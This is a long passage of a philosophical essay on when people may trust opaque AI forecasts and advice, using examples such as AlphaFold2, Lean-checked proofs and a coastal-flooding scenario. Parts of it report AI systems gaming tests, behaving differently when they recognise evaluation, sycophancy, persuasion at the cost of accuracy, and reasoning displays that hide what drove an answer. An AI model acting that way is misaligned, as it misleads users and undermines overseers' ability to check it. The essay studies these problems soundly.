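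Moral deference can still be rational. McGrath (2023) argues that the fact that someone holds a moral view can sometimes be a good reason for others to adopt it, even when that person has no non-moral information that the others lack. But she holds that this doesn't make moral expertise just like other kinds of expertise.

People may come to treat AI systems as moral experts. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Participants also preferred an earlier model's justifications for moral judgements to those written by a representative sample of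 Americans.

The ratings are evidence that people find the advice persuasive, and perhaps that it is clear and considerate. They don't establish that it is right, because the raters had only their own moral views to check it against. A system could guess what each reader already thinks about a yes-or-no question and argue well for that answer. If readers were evenly divided on every question, the system could get top marks from all of them and still give the wrong answer half the time.

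## Whether trust in AI can rest on anyone's understanding

Coastal voters who choose the values themselves still need a forecast of what storms will do to the walls. According to premise 3, their trust in an AI system's forecast can be warranted in the same way as their trust in a panel's. One reason to deny this is that Hardwig requires a chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence, and the engineers in version B can't explain why their system predicts what it does.

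### Processes that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys named this condition, and Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, bases an argument on it that bears directly on version B. For Humphreys, a process is epistemically opaque to someone if she doesn't know everything about it relevant to justifying its result. A flood model is opaque to most voters in this sense, but a voter with enough time and talent could learn how it works by studying hydrology. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of this. Humphreys argued in 2009 that many scientific computations were already essentially opaque to all humans.

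Durán (2025) explains in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that Humphreys compared computations with mathematical proofs. A mathematician can justify a theorem by going through its proof line by line, but nobody can do the same for a computation with a thousand trillion steps, which would take about 32 million years at one step per second without sleep. Humphreys thought speed was the root of the problem, since a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down enough to examine each step.

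The blog Crooked Timber (2026) credits him with realising about thirty years ago that a neural network could be inscrutable and still be useful for gaining knowledge. He thought computational science would have to stop insisting on transparency and find another way to justify its results.

The panel's work in version A may also be essentially opaque by Humphreys's definition, because hydrologists run their models on computers and nobody checks all the arithmetic. But the hydrologists know what the equations stand for. If one term represents the way a shallow bay raises a storm surge, they can say why it belongs in the model. The neural network in version B contains millions or billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit past data, and its engineers usually can't say what any one of them represents. Checking every multiplication would show them only that the computer had done its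 sums correctly, so nobody in version B can explain why those sums should predict storms.

### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen uses "trust" in a more demanding sense than premise 3 does. A climber relies on her rope, and if it breaks she is disappointed. If her partner lets go of the rope to answer his phone, he has betrayed her. In Koskinen's sense, people can trust only agents who are capable of betrayal and can answer for what they do. Her argument runs as follows:

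1. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they can't check, and science manages this dependence through trust between people who can answer for what they do.
2. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it.
3. An opaque AI system can't answer for what it does, and nobody understands it well enough to take full responsibility for it.

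Conclusion: the accepted account of how scientists can justifiably depend on things they can't check doesn't cover opaque AI.

Many philosophers of science have defended Hardwig's idea that researchers have to trust each other's honesty. Researchers also need their colleagues to make acceptable value judgments, for instance about whether leaving a doomed town off a list of towns in danger is worse than including a safe one. Scientists reduce the need for trust by training newcomers, reviewing each other's papers and keeping records that others can check. But they can't remove it, because reviewers and record-keepers have to be honest too.

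The same idea explains why instruments have caused no special difficulty. People who cross a bridge trust the engineers and builders, not the steel. A biologist who couldn't build a microscope trusts its makers to have followed accepted procedures.

No one fully understands how opaque AI works, including its developers. Koskinen illustrates the danger with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, round patch of jumbled colours that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. It isn't entirely clear why the trick works. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she could easily miss an equally serious mistake that looked plausible.

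Koskinen considers whether a scientist and her AI system could count as one agent, with the scientist answering for both. Scientists already answer for conclusions that depend on their own memories, although they can't observe how memory works. Koskinen doubts that treating the two as one agent helps, because nobody can explain how an opaque AI system works. If somebody challenges a scientist about an ordinary instrument that she uses without thinking, she can stop and explain how it works or find a person who can.

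Relying on opaque AI may still be justified in some cases. Koskinen does not object to scientists getting a hypothesis from an AI system and then testing it by other means. If the coastal ministry had first learned from an AI system that the walls might fail, and hydrologists had then confirmed this independently, the case would be much like version A. But she argues that philosophers have no satisfactory account of why it is acceptable for scientists to use AI outputs as evidence. A critic of premise 3 has to show that no other account would be satisfactory.

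### Answering for a system one can't follow

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, agrees that science needs trust between people, but thinks that developers can take responsibility for opaque systems. He also points out that opacity is often avoidable. Some machine learning models, such as decision trees, are simple enough for people to follow, and on well-structured data they often predict about as well as neural networks. If such a model could forecast equally well, the ministry would have little excuse for using the opaque one.

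Peters's main objection is that "taking responsibility" can mean two things. It might require fully understanding how a system produces its results, or only being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Koskinen's argument depends on the stronger meaning, which Peters considers far too demanding. Nobody fully understands why a three-year-old does what he does, but his parents are usually liable for the damage he causes. Researchers can't fully trace how their own minds reach a conclusion either, so by the stronger standard nobody, including the researcher, could take responsibility for a researcher's work.

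The example of the child isn't very persuasive, because parents who pay for a window their son broke don't thereby give anyone a reason to believe what he says. Koskinen draws a similar distinction in a 2024 rejoinder, *We Still Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. She accepts that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for the opaque tools they build, but argues that they can't take *informed epistemic* responsibility, which would mean vouching for the results because they know the basis for them.

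The objection that human minds are opaque too is harder to dismiss. Koskinen replies that scientists don't offer their thought processes as justification. A chemist may get an idea in a dream, but she publishes measurements and arguments that others can assess. If scientists use a classifier, Koskinen wants somebody to be able to explain its criteria on request, because otherwise nobody can guarantee that the value judgments built into those criteria are acceptable. Some software tries to explain an opaque system's results afterwards, but she thinks it doesn't give other researchers enough to judge whether the results are valid.

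In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. To support it, she points to plaques in a certain region and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. Peters thinks explanation software can in principle provide the same kinds of support by highlighting the features that most affected a result, describing the system's training and reporting its accuracy. Developers can test the explanations, for instance by masking a highlighted feature to see whether performance drops. No single method is foolproof, but they can be more confident if several agree. Peters adds that trust comes in degrees, so research that uses opaque AI might deserve somewhat less trust than purely human research and still deserve enough.

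Peters is right that nobody demands complete transparency from people. But when the radiologist points to the plaques, other doctors can judge whether she had a good reason, because they know that plaques are connected with the disease. A highlighted feature is equally helpful only if people can connect it with something they already know. In a well-known example that Durán also uses, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and anyone who learns this can see that it is a bad reason.

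If the coastal forecast depended heavily on the depth of each bay, hydrologists could say that this makes sense. If it depended on a combination of four hundred measurements that no theory mentions, they could say much less and would have to fall back on past accuracy, the last of the radiologist's reasons.

### AlphaFold2 and the tests its makers did not run

Past accuracy may be enough to justify trust in an AI system, even if no one understands how it works. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, defends this view using AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's neural network for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Ortmann argues that scientists can justifiably rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have properly tested it and compellingly established its reliability for the task at hand.

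AlphaFold2 proved itself in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, according to *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023). Laboratories find the shapes of some proteins by experiment and hold back the results. The competing teams get only the sequences and, according to Bioscience.fi's *Structural biology in the era of artificial intelligence*, have several weeks to submit predictions. Independent scientists then score how closely each prediction matches the experimental shape. A score of around 90 counts as competitive with experimental methods.

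In 2020, about a hundred teams predicted the shapes of about a hundred sections of proteins, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Has the problem of protein folding been solved* (2020). AlphaFold2 did so well that the organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, an account by a researcher in the field, agrees, although AlphaFold2 had made parts of the field's research obsolete.

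DeepMind had no control over the most important parts of this test. The contest organisers chose the proteins, as an article from 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, notes. DeepMind couldn't have trained the system on the answers, because nobody had published them. Other people measured the true shapes with methods that don't depend on AlphaFold2, and independent assessors did the scoring. The contest was also more than twenty years old when DeepMind first did well there in 2018, so nobody had designed it to favour the company's product.

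If Ortmann is right, scientists may rely on an instrument that nobody fully understands, and Koskinen's second premise is false. Her first premise is unaffected, because a biologist who uses AlphaFold2 still has to trust the experimenters not to have invented the shapes and the organisers not to have leaked them. The chain of trust still ends with people who have evidence, but their evidence is that the predictions tend to be accurate. Hardwig thought such evidence only helps to show that an expert knows her subject, but for AlphaFold2 it seems to be enough by itself.

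Philosophers disagree about how new this is. Ortmann thinks that dependence on AI poses no novel problems for social epistemology. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold2, are philosophically novel. If Duede is right, the words "in the same way" make premise 3 too strong. But the argument could do without them, since voters need only good reason to think a source reliable, and that reason needn't be the same kind for an AI system as for a panel.

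Proteins are also an unusually easy case, because experimenters can measure a protein's shape and predicting it requires few value judgments. Koskinen's worry about hidden value judgments applies more naturally to a list of doomed towns.

A good test result doesn't automatically extend to other tasks either. AlphaFold2's successor, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the Substack writer couteiral praises its design but says that people can't trust its predictions the way they can trust AlphaFold2's. Couteiral reports that independent analyses found that AlphaFold 3 tends to reproduce its training data and makes egregious mistakes.

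### Judging an algorithm from outside

The philosopher Juan Durán has developed a general theory of when people may believe an algorithm they can't follow, which he calls computational reliabilism. It adapts an idea of Alvin Goldman's, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs most of the time. They don't need to know how it does so. To find out whether it is reliable, he would have them look at three kinds of indicator:

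- technical performance, such as how well its outputs match real data, how often it makes errors, and whether similar methods have worked before
- scientific practice, including whether experts have based it on concepts and theories that their field accepts
- social assessment, meaning whether scientists and other communities have debated, tested and replicated its results

Durán compares this with how people come to rely on a microscope. Its makers used the laws of optics, it has worked well in practice, and trained observers can accept or reject what a colleague claims to have seen.

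Durán doesn't think high accuracy is enough to justify believing what an AI system reports. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang tested a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network scored 0.954 at telling the two groups apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, it did no better than chance, which suggests that it had first found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that the network could justify believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang had built nothing about these into the network.

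An algorithm can also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgment. Likewise, the coastal system's record on short-range forecasts doesn't by itself show that its fifty-year forecasts are reliable.

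Koskinen agrees that an earlier version of the theory, by Durán and Nico Formanek, accurately describes how scientists use opaque systems, but she objects that it ignores who is responsible for them. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) see a gap between epistemic and normative justification in a related defence of medical AI by Durán and Karin Jongsma. A doctor might be justified in believing an algorithm's diagnosis without being justified in treating the patient on that basis.

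*The epistemic cost of opacity* argues that such a doctor doesn't even *know* that the diagnosis is right. From his perspective it could easily be false, despite his evidence that the system is reliable, so he is lucky when it is true. That may be correct, but premise 2 requires only good reason to think the source reliable, which the doctor has, and not knowledge that the diagnosis is right.

### Rare errors that matter

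Humphreys came to doubt that reliability in this sense is enough. In a 2020 talk that Durán discusses, he argued that people must weigh how often an algorithm is right against how bad its errors are. A single egregious error can be reason to stop treating it as a source of knowledge, even if its success rate hardly changes. Durán gives the example of an algorithm that has always matched faces correctly and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

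Something similar happened to the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software that worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and the figure for its horizontal velocity became too large for the software to store. Ariane 4's successful flights had given the software a good record without ever testing it at that speed.

Even if conditions don't change, a good record can only partly rule out rare errors. Suppose a system makes a disastrous error in one forecast out of 100 on average, and its errors are independent. It has about a 5% chance of making 300 forecasts without such an error. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is about 74%. So 300 forecasts without a disastrous error are fairly good evidence against the higher rate but very weak evidence against the lower one.

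Durán's answer depends on what caused the error. He suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions to find out whether the error was random. If independent runs produce the same serious error, it is probably systematic. If the error was a one-off, users have had what he calls epistemic bad luck and can still regard the algorithm as reliable.

A systematic error means that people were judging the algorithm by indicators that were inadequate, incorrect or incomplete. Durán recommends a different response in each case:

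| What was wrong | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator holds only under certain conditions | Face recognition designed for uncovered faces meets people in surgical masks | Suspend judgment until the old conditions return or engineers adapt the algorithm |
| People used the wrong indicator | Wu and Zhang treated accuracy at sorting faces as evidence about criminality | Adopt a better indicator and reassess the algorithm |
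| An indicator was missing | The NarxCare system flagged a woman as misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Let the relevant community examine the output and, if necessary, overrule the earlier assessment |

Durán admits that these measures probably won't cover every case. He also worries that if one serious error is enough to condemn an algorithm, Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory can provide. This worry seems fair. People don't necessarily stop consulting a good doctor after one terrible mistake, though they will want to know why she made it.

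But Durán's answer mostly covers what to do after someone notices an error. As a reviewer of his article pointed out, people can't always rerun an algorithm, and by the time the error in Ariane 5 was noticed, the rocket had already exploded. If the coastal forecast is badly wrong, the voters may find out only after they have demolished the harbour. For them, the most useful part of his answer is that critical outputs deserve extra scrutiny beforehand. Durán doesn't want people to cross-check everything, since that would defeat the purpose of using algorithms, but a forecast that could lead twelve towns to move is an obvious candidate for checking.

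### Reasons for the people who have to act

An algorithm can be reliable even if nobody has any reason to think so. If a minister picked a forecasting system by drawing lots and happened to get the best one, its forecasts would be reliable, but he couldn't defend his choice in parliament. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) argues that computational reliabilism is meant to guide action, so the people responsible need reasons to think a system is reliable, and they must be able to assess those reasons and defend them in public. Durán and Formanek had already asked for such reasons, and Schmidt and Blatt try to work out who could have them.

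Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for police officers, who might use it to search a suspected bomb laboratory. The map works for radiation from solid objects but can mislead an officer if the contamination isn't solid. An officer who doesn't know this may walk into danger with the same map that another officer reads correctly. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that people should assess the reliability of the whole process by which a particular user forms a belief, as well as the machine's accuracy. They also think this process must be more reliable when the moral stakes are higher.

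The same applies to voters. Suppose the system gives an 80% chance that storms will overtop the walls within forty years, but most voters hear only that the walls will fail. They will be more certain than the forecast justifies, however accurate it is.

Voters can't assess the system themselves, and they may struggle to choose between the experts who say they can. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want certifiers, institutions that test systems by recognised standards and whose own work is scrutinised by other experts. They think people in liberal democracies will usually be justified in trusting certifiers, because free speech allows critics to expose misconduct.

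Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main components and design choices, the problems the developers expect, and what they have done about them. It helps certifiers work out where errors might come from, but doesn't explain how the system reached a particular result. Certifiers would therefore still need some knowledge of the system's internals, even though they judge it from outside. They would also check that users have learned the system's limits.

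Certification partly meets Koskinen's demand for people who can answer for their work. Unlike a hydrologist, a certifier can't explain why the walls will fail, but she can answer for having tested the system properly, and she can lose her job if she faked the results. A resident who asks why her town has to go would still get no explanation of the forecast, but she would get reasons to believe it that she can dispute, and somebody to dispute them with.

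### What the replies have in common

AlphaFold2 is a strong counterexample to the claim that people can never justifiably rely on a system nobody understands. The opacity of the AI system in version B is therefore not enough on its own to reject premise 3. But all the replies to Koskinen rely on testing by people who didn't build the system. Peters wants independent bodies to audit what developers do, Ortmann relies on trustworthy evaluators, Durán on scientists who try to replicate the results, and Schmidt and Blatt on certifiers.

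So premise 3 depends on whether anyone can run such tests on advice that people use to set goals. The organisers of the protein contest could compare every prediction with a measured shape. If the coastal ministry asked an AI system whether to keep three of the twelve towns, it would be much less clear what anyone could compare the answer with.

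## Whether an AI's advice on goals can be checked from outside

Experimenters can measure a protein, but nobody can yet measure what storms will do to a sea wall forty years from now. To assess an AI system's advice about the coast, outsiders can look for another way to check the advice or judge the system itself, as Anderson describes citizens judging experts.

### Checking an answer without following it

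Checking the advice itself is sometimes surprisingly easy. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and the AI company Anthropic each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem in theoretical computer science since 1979. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 table, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out, the formula has more than six billion terms. The determinant, a close relative of the permanent, can be calculated without writing out all its terms. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

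Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and few people could follow it. But Anthropic and OpenAI also published versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, Anthropic's version passed three independently built checkers. Anyone can repeat these checks, so even people who distrust Anthropic can have excellent reason to believe the result.

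Experts benefit from computer-checkable proofs too. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen partly solved a problem about quantum games, and OpenAI later announced a full solution. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the new proof is correct because it reportedly has a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, though he expects to need some time to digest it.

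Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose the coastal ministry wants a proof that every town on a list lies above the flood line, but the list in the formal file is empty by mistake. Lean will accept the proof, because no town on an empty list lies below the line. The same limit applies to serious mathematics. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) describes a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers, found with an unreleased Anthropic model. According to the proof's documentation, a human reader has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the published conjecture. Somebody therefore has to understand what has been proved, which is usually much easier than understanding why it is true.

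Even a checked proof of the right statement sometimes leaves out what people need to know. Suppose an AI system finds a new attack on a type of code that banks use, and Lean confirms that the mathematics is right. The banks want to know whether their code is still safe to use. They can't learn that from a theorem, because it depends on how their version differs from the one in the proof and how much better the attack could get.

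The banks could ask a panel of human cryptographers, who could study the attack once it was written down, however hard it had been to find. The panel might conclude that the attack doesn't yet threaten the banks' version of the code but will probably improve, and advise the banks to start moving to another code.

The panel could do this because the system had produced an argument. Laypeople could then judge the specialists by their qualifications and interests, as in version A. If the system had only said that the code was unsafe, the panel would have had much less to examine.

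The forecast in version B resembles such an announcement. It contains no proof for Lean to check, and no hydrologist can retrace the reasoning behind it. The outcome would show whether the forecast was right, but the voters have to decide before then.

### How long a record would have to be

The ministry could instead look at the system's record on similar questions. Suppose people compare *n* of its past forecasts with what happened and find no bad failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The ministry would need about 300 resolved cases without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

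Hurricane forecasters can collect 300 cases fairly quickly, but an adviser on fifty-year plans can't. Even if the adviser made five fifty-year forecasts and all were correct, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would be about 45%.

The engineers could try to speed this up by training a copy of the system only on data from before 1970 and asking it to forecast the next fifty years for 300 harbours. This would be a useful test, but a storm that hits one harbour usually hits its neighbours too. If the 300 harbours lay on ten coasts, and all the forecasts for a coast succeeded or failed together, the engineers would have only ten independent cases and an upper bound of about 26%. The sea may also behave differently in the next fifty years from how it behaved in the last fifty.

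### Judging the system's competence

When people can't check the advice directly, they have to judge whether its source deserves trust. Anderson's tests of competence, honesty and responsibility to critics are for human experts, but *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis on AI and testimony, supports extending such tests to AI. It argues that people deciding which AI systems to rely on can treat them *as if* they were human testifiers, without supposing that they have human intentions.

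A voter can quickly look up a hydrologist's degree and publications. These are evidence of competence even on questions where nobody has tested the hydrologist, because a person who has mastered storm surges almost certainly understands tides. An AI system has test scores instead, which are a less certain guide to how it will do on other tasks. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who see a system do well at a narrow task may assume that it is competent more broadly.

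*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers and experts agree on minimum standards of competence for each field before companies deploy AI systems widely in it. Experts would supervise the tests, compare the system's answers with outcomes, and try to make it fail. They would also test whether it can tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse.

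If an AI system comes to know more than its evaluators, they may be unable to grade its answers. Marchal and colleagues suggest that evaluators should then judge whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Testability is a good standard, but relying on plausibility is risky. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* observed that AI systems seemed to be improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially on tasks that are hard to check.

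Ordinary users have the same difficulty checking an AI's advice. Lack and colleagues compare a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. The owner soon learns how far to trust the machine, because she can see when the cycle ends. But most people who ask a chatbot about coastal policy never find out whether its answer was right.

### Judging its honesty

Anderson's citizen looks for conflicts of interest and past deceit. She can find out who owns an AI system and what they might gain from a sea wall. But a system can also mislead people without anyone intending it. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026) that training models to win users' approval can make them overconfident and sycophantic. One user can hardly detect this, because she sees only the answers she gets, but a tester could ask about the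 sea wall once as a fisherman and once as a property developer, and compare the replies.

Experiments on political persuasion give a more specific reason for caution, because the training and instructions that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training models to persuade increased their effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive instruction told models to supply plenty of facts and evidence. With that instruction, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.

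In Goldman's account, a novice who can't judge an expert's arguments takes the expert's ready answers as some evidence of knowledge. In these experiments, a model that supplied more facts was often less accurate. The researchers had told the models to persuade people, so the results don't show that a model told to inform people would mislead them. But voters often can't see what instructions a system has received.

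Even models given the same instructions can differ in accuracy. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) report experiments they ran before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models that argued for their opponents. A voter who had talked to only one of the models would have had little chance of noticing the difference.

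Many systems now display their reasoning before they answer, but this may not give the voters in version B what they lack, because the displayed reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the displayed reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the displayed reasoning is complete.

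Lack and colleagues think displayed reasoning can also make deference more tempting. Because it looks like human deliberation, people may think the system could make a judgement on their behalf. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference, since people also have to believe that the system knows more than they do. But they cite evidence that merely offering an explanation can increase trust, even when its content is random. Trusting a forecast for that reason isn't warranted.

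Developers can look for dishonesty more systematically than voters can, by running a model through thousands of situations in which it could mislead somebody. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test every situation, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Models don't always behave better in tests, however. In one OpenAI study, the models most inclined to game tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were informative, though inexact.

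Outsiders have reviewed some of this evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

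The reassurance that a model is too weak to do much harm becomes weaker as models improve. People would want to consult a highly capable system about the future of a coastline, and they would need evidence of its honesty that doesn't depend on its being weak.

The review also shows how little a layperson can find out alone. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A citizen who had carefully read all the public evidence would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

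### Judging whether it answers its critics

For Anderson, a responsible expert shares her data and replies to objections. An AI system will reply to every objection, so it easily passes Anderson's test for people who ignore refutations. But the test wasn't designed to catch a flattering system, which abandons a correct answer as soon as the user objects. The fisherman could check for this by giving the system a good reason to doubt the forecast and then an absurd one. If both change its answer equally, its readiness to revise gives him no reason to trust it.

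Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to be able to show what evidence they used, how much weight they gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions their conclusions would no longer hold. They admit that current systems often produce plausible explanations that don't reflect how the systems reached their answers. But some of the conditions an agent states are useful even if its explanation is false. If the agent forecasts how often the water will pass a mark on the harbour gauge, people can check the gauge without believing anything the agent wrote about storms.

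Outside reviewers can also publicly disagree with AI companies, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have been mixed. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

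Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to prepare a related report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication because it was proprietary and might have helped competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed, though Anthropic may have had a good commercial reason for removing it. METR's access also depends on company policy. For instance, Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing from it.

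In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists have to trust them not to lie but don't have to trust their judgement. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to pass them.

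### Lange's conditions for withholding trust

A voter can't carry out all these investigations before each decision. Lange offers a simpler rule for dealing with an AI system that has proved more reliable than its users. People should defer to it by default, but withhold or reconsider their trust in any of these circumstances:

- domain mismatch: the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system
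- undermined reliability: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- conflicting authority: a human expert or AI system of comparable reliability disagrees
- novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider

The rule is sensible, but people can follow it only if they can tell when these circumstances arise. Lange himself points out that AI systems lack the signs that expose a bad human expert, such as hesitation and self-doubt.

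Domain mismatch is easy to detect in version B. Engineers have tested the system on short-range forecasts, and the voters want a fifty-year forecast. Under Lange's rule, they shouldn't simply defer, however good the short-range record is. It is much harder to say where the validated domain of a general-purpose chatbot ends. A model may do well in exams on hydrology, law and public finance, but there may be no test of whether it can combine these subjects into a plan for twelve towns.

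A single user will rarely see evidence of systematic bias. Suppose a system advises many governments on choices between a large contract and a small one, in cases where an unbiased adviser would recommend each half the time. If the system recommends the large one 55% of the time, a ministry that has asked it ten questions can't detect the bias from the answers. An auditor would need nearly 800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, and so would have to collect answers from many users.

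Anyone can notice that a hydrologist disagrees with the system, but it is harder to know whether the hydrologist is comparably reliable. If AI forecasts become much better than human ones, no human will be comparably reliable, so only other AI systems will be able to trigger this condition. Lange also worries that human experts will lose their skills if they always defer. His rule is meant to prevent this by keeping them involved, but a ministry that wanted to save money might stop employing them.

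Users often have evidence of their own. A fisherman may know that the harbour authority strengthened the old wall in 1987, though no database records it. But he can't see whether an opaque system has already accounted for this, and Lange thinks a system's general success may lead users to assume it has. Lange suggests that users give the system their evidence and ask for a new assessment. That is reasonable as long as somebody has checked that the system responds differently to good and bad reasons.

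Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the requirements for such deference. Systems that read medical images come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical trials, stick to a well-defined task, and let doctors question strange results. A system that advises countries on their goals is far from meeting these requirements.

### When several systems agree

If one system is hard to assess, the ministry could ask several. As with Dellsén's climate scientists, agreement is most informative when the advisers are independent. If three independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, and they agree on a yes-or-no question where both answers were equally likely beforehand, they are right about 99.9% of the time.

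Now suppose a shared flaw makes all three wrong together on 5% of questions. Each adviser is still right 90% of the time overall, so on the remaining questions each makes an independent error about 5.3% of the time. All three are then right on about 81% of questions and all wrong on about 5%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 81 out of 86, or about 94%. Asking more advisers with the same flaw makes things slightly worse:

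| Advisers who all agree | Independent errors | Shared flaw on 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 92% |

The last figure is lower because ten independent advisers will often include at least one who is wrong, whereas the shared flaw makes all ten agree every time. Unanimity among many similar systems is therefore partly a sign that they share a mistake.

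Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked at random from three wrong answers. Models by the same developer made especially similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

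These figures don't measure how often three systems would all be wrong about sea walls. People would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But the studies are evidence against treating systems from different companies as independent sources. Marchal and colleagues give a likely reason: developers train their systems on overlapping data and for similar objectives. They also warn that AI agents could fill the internet with material that seems to come from many independent sources.

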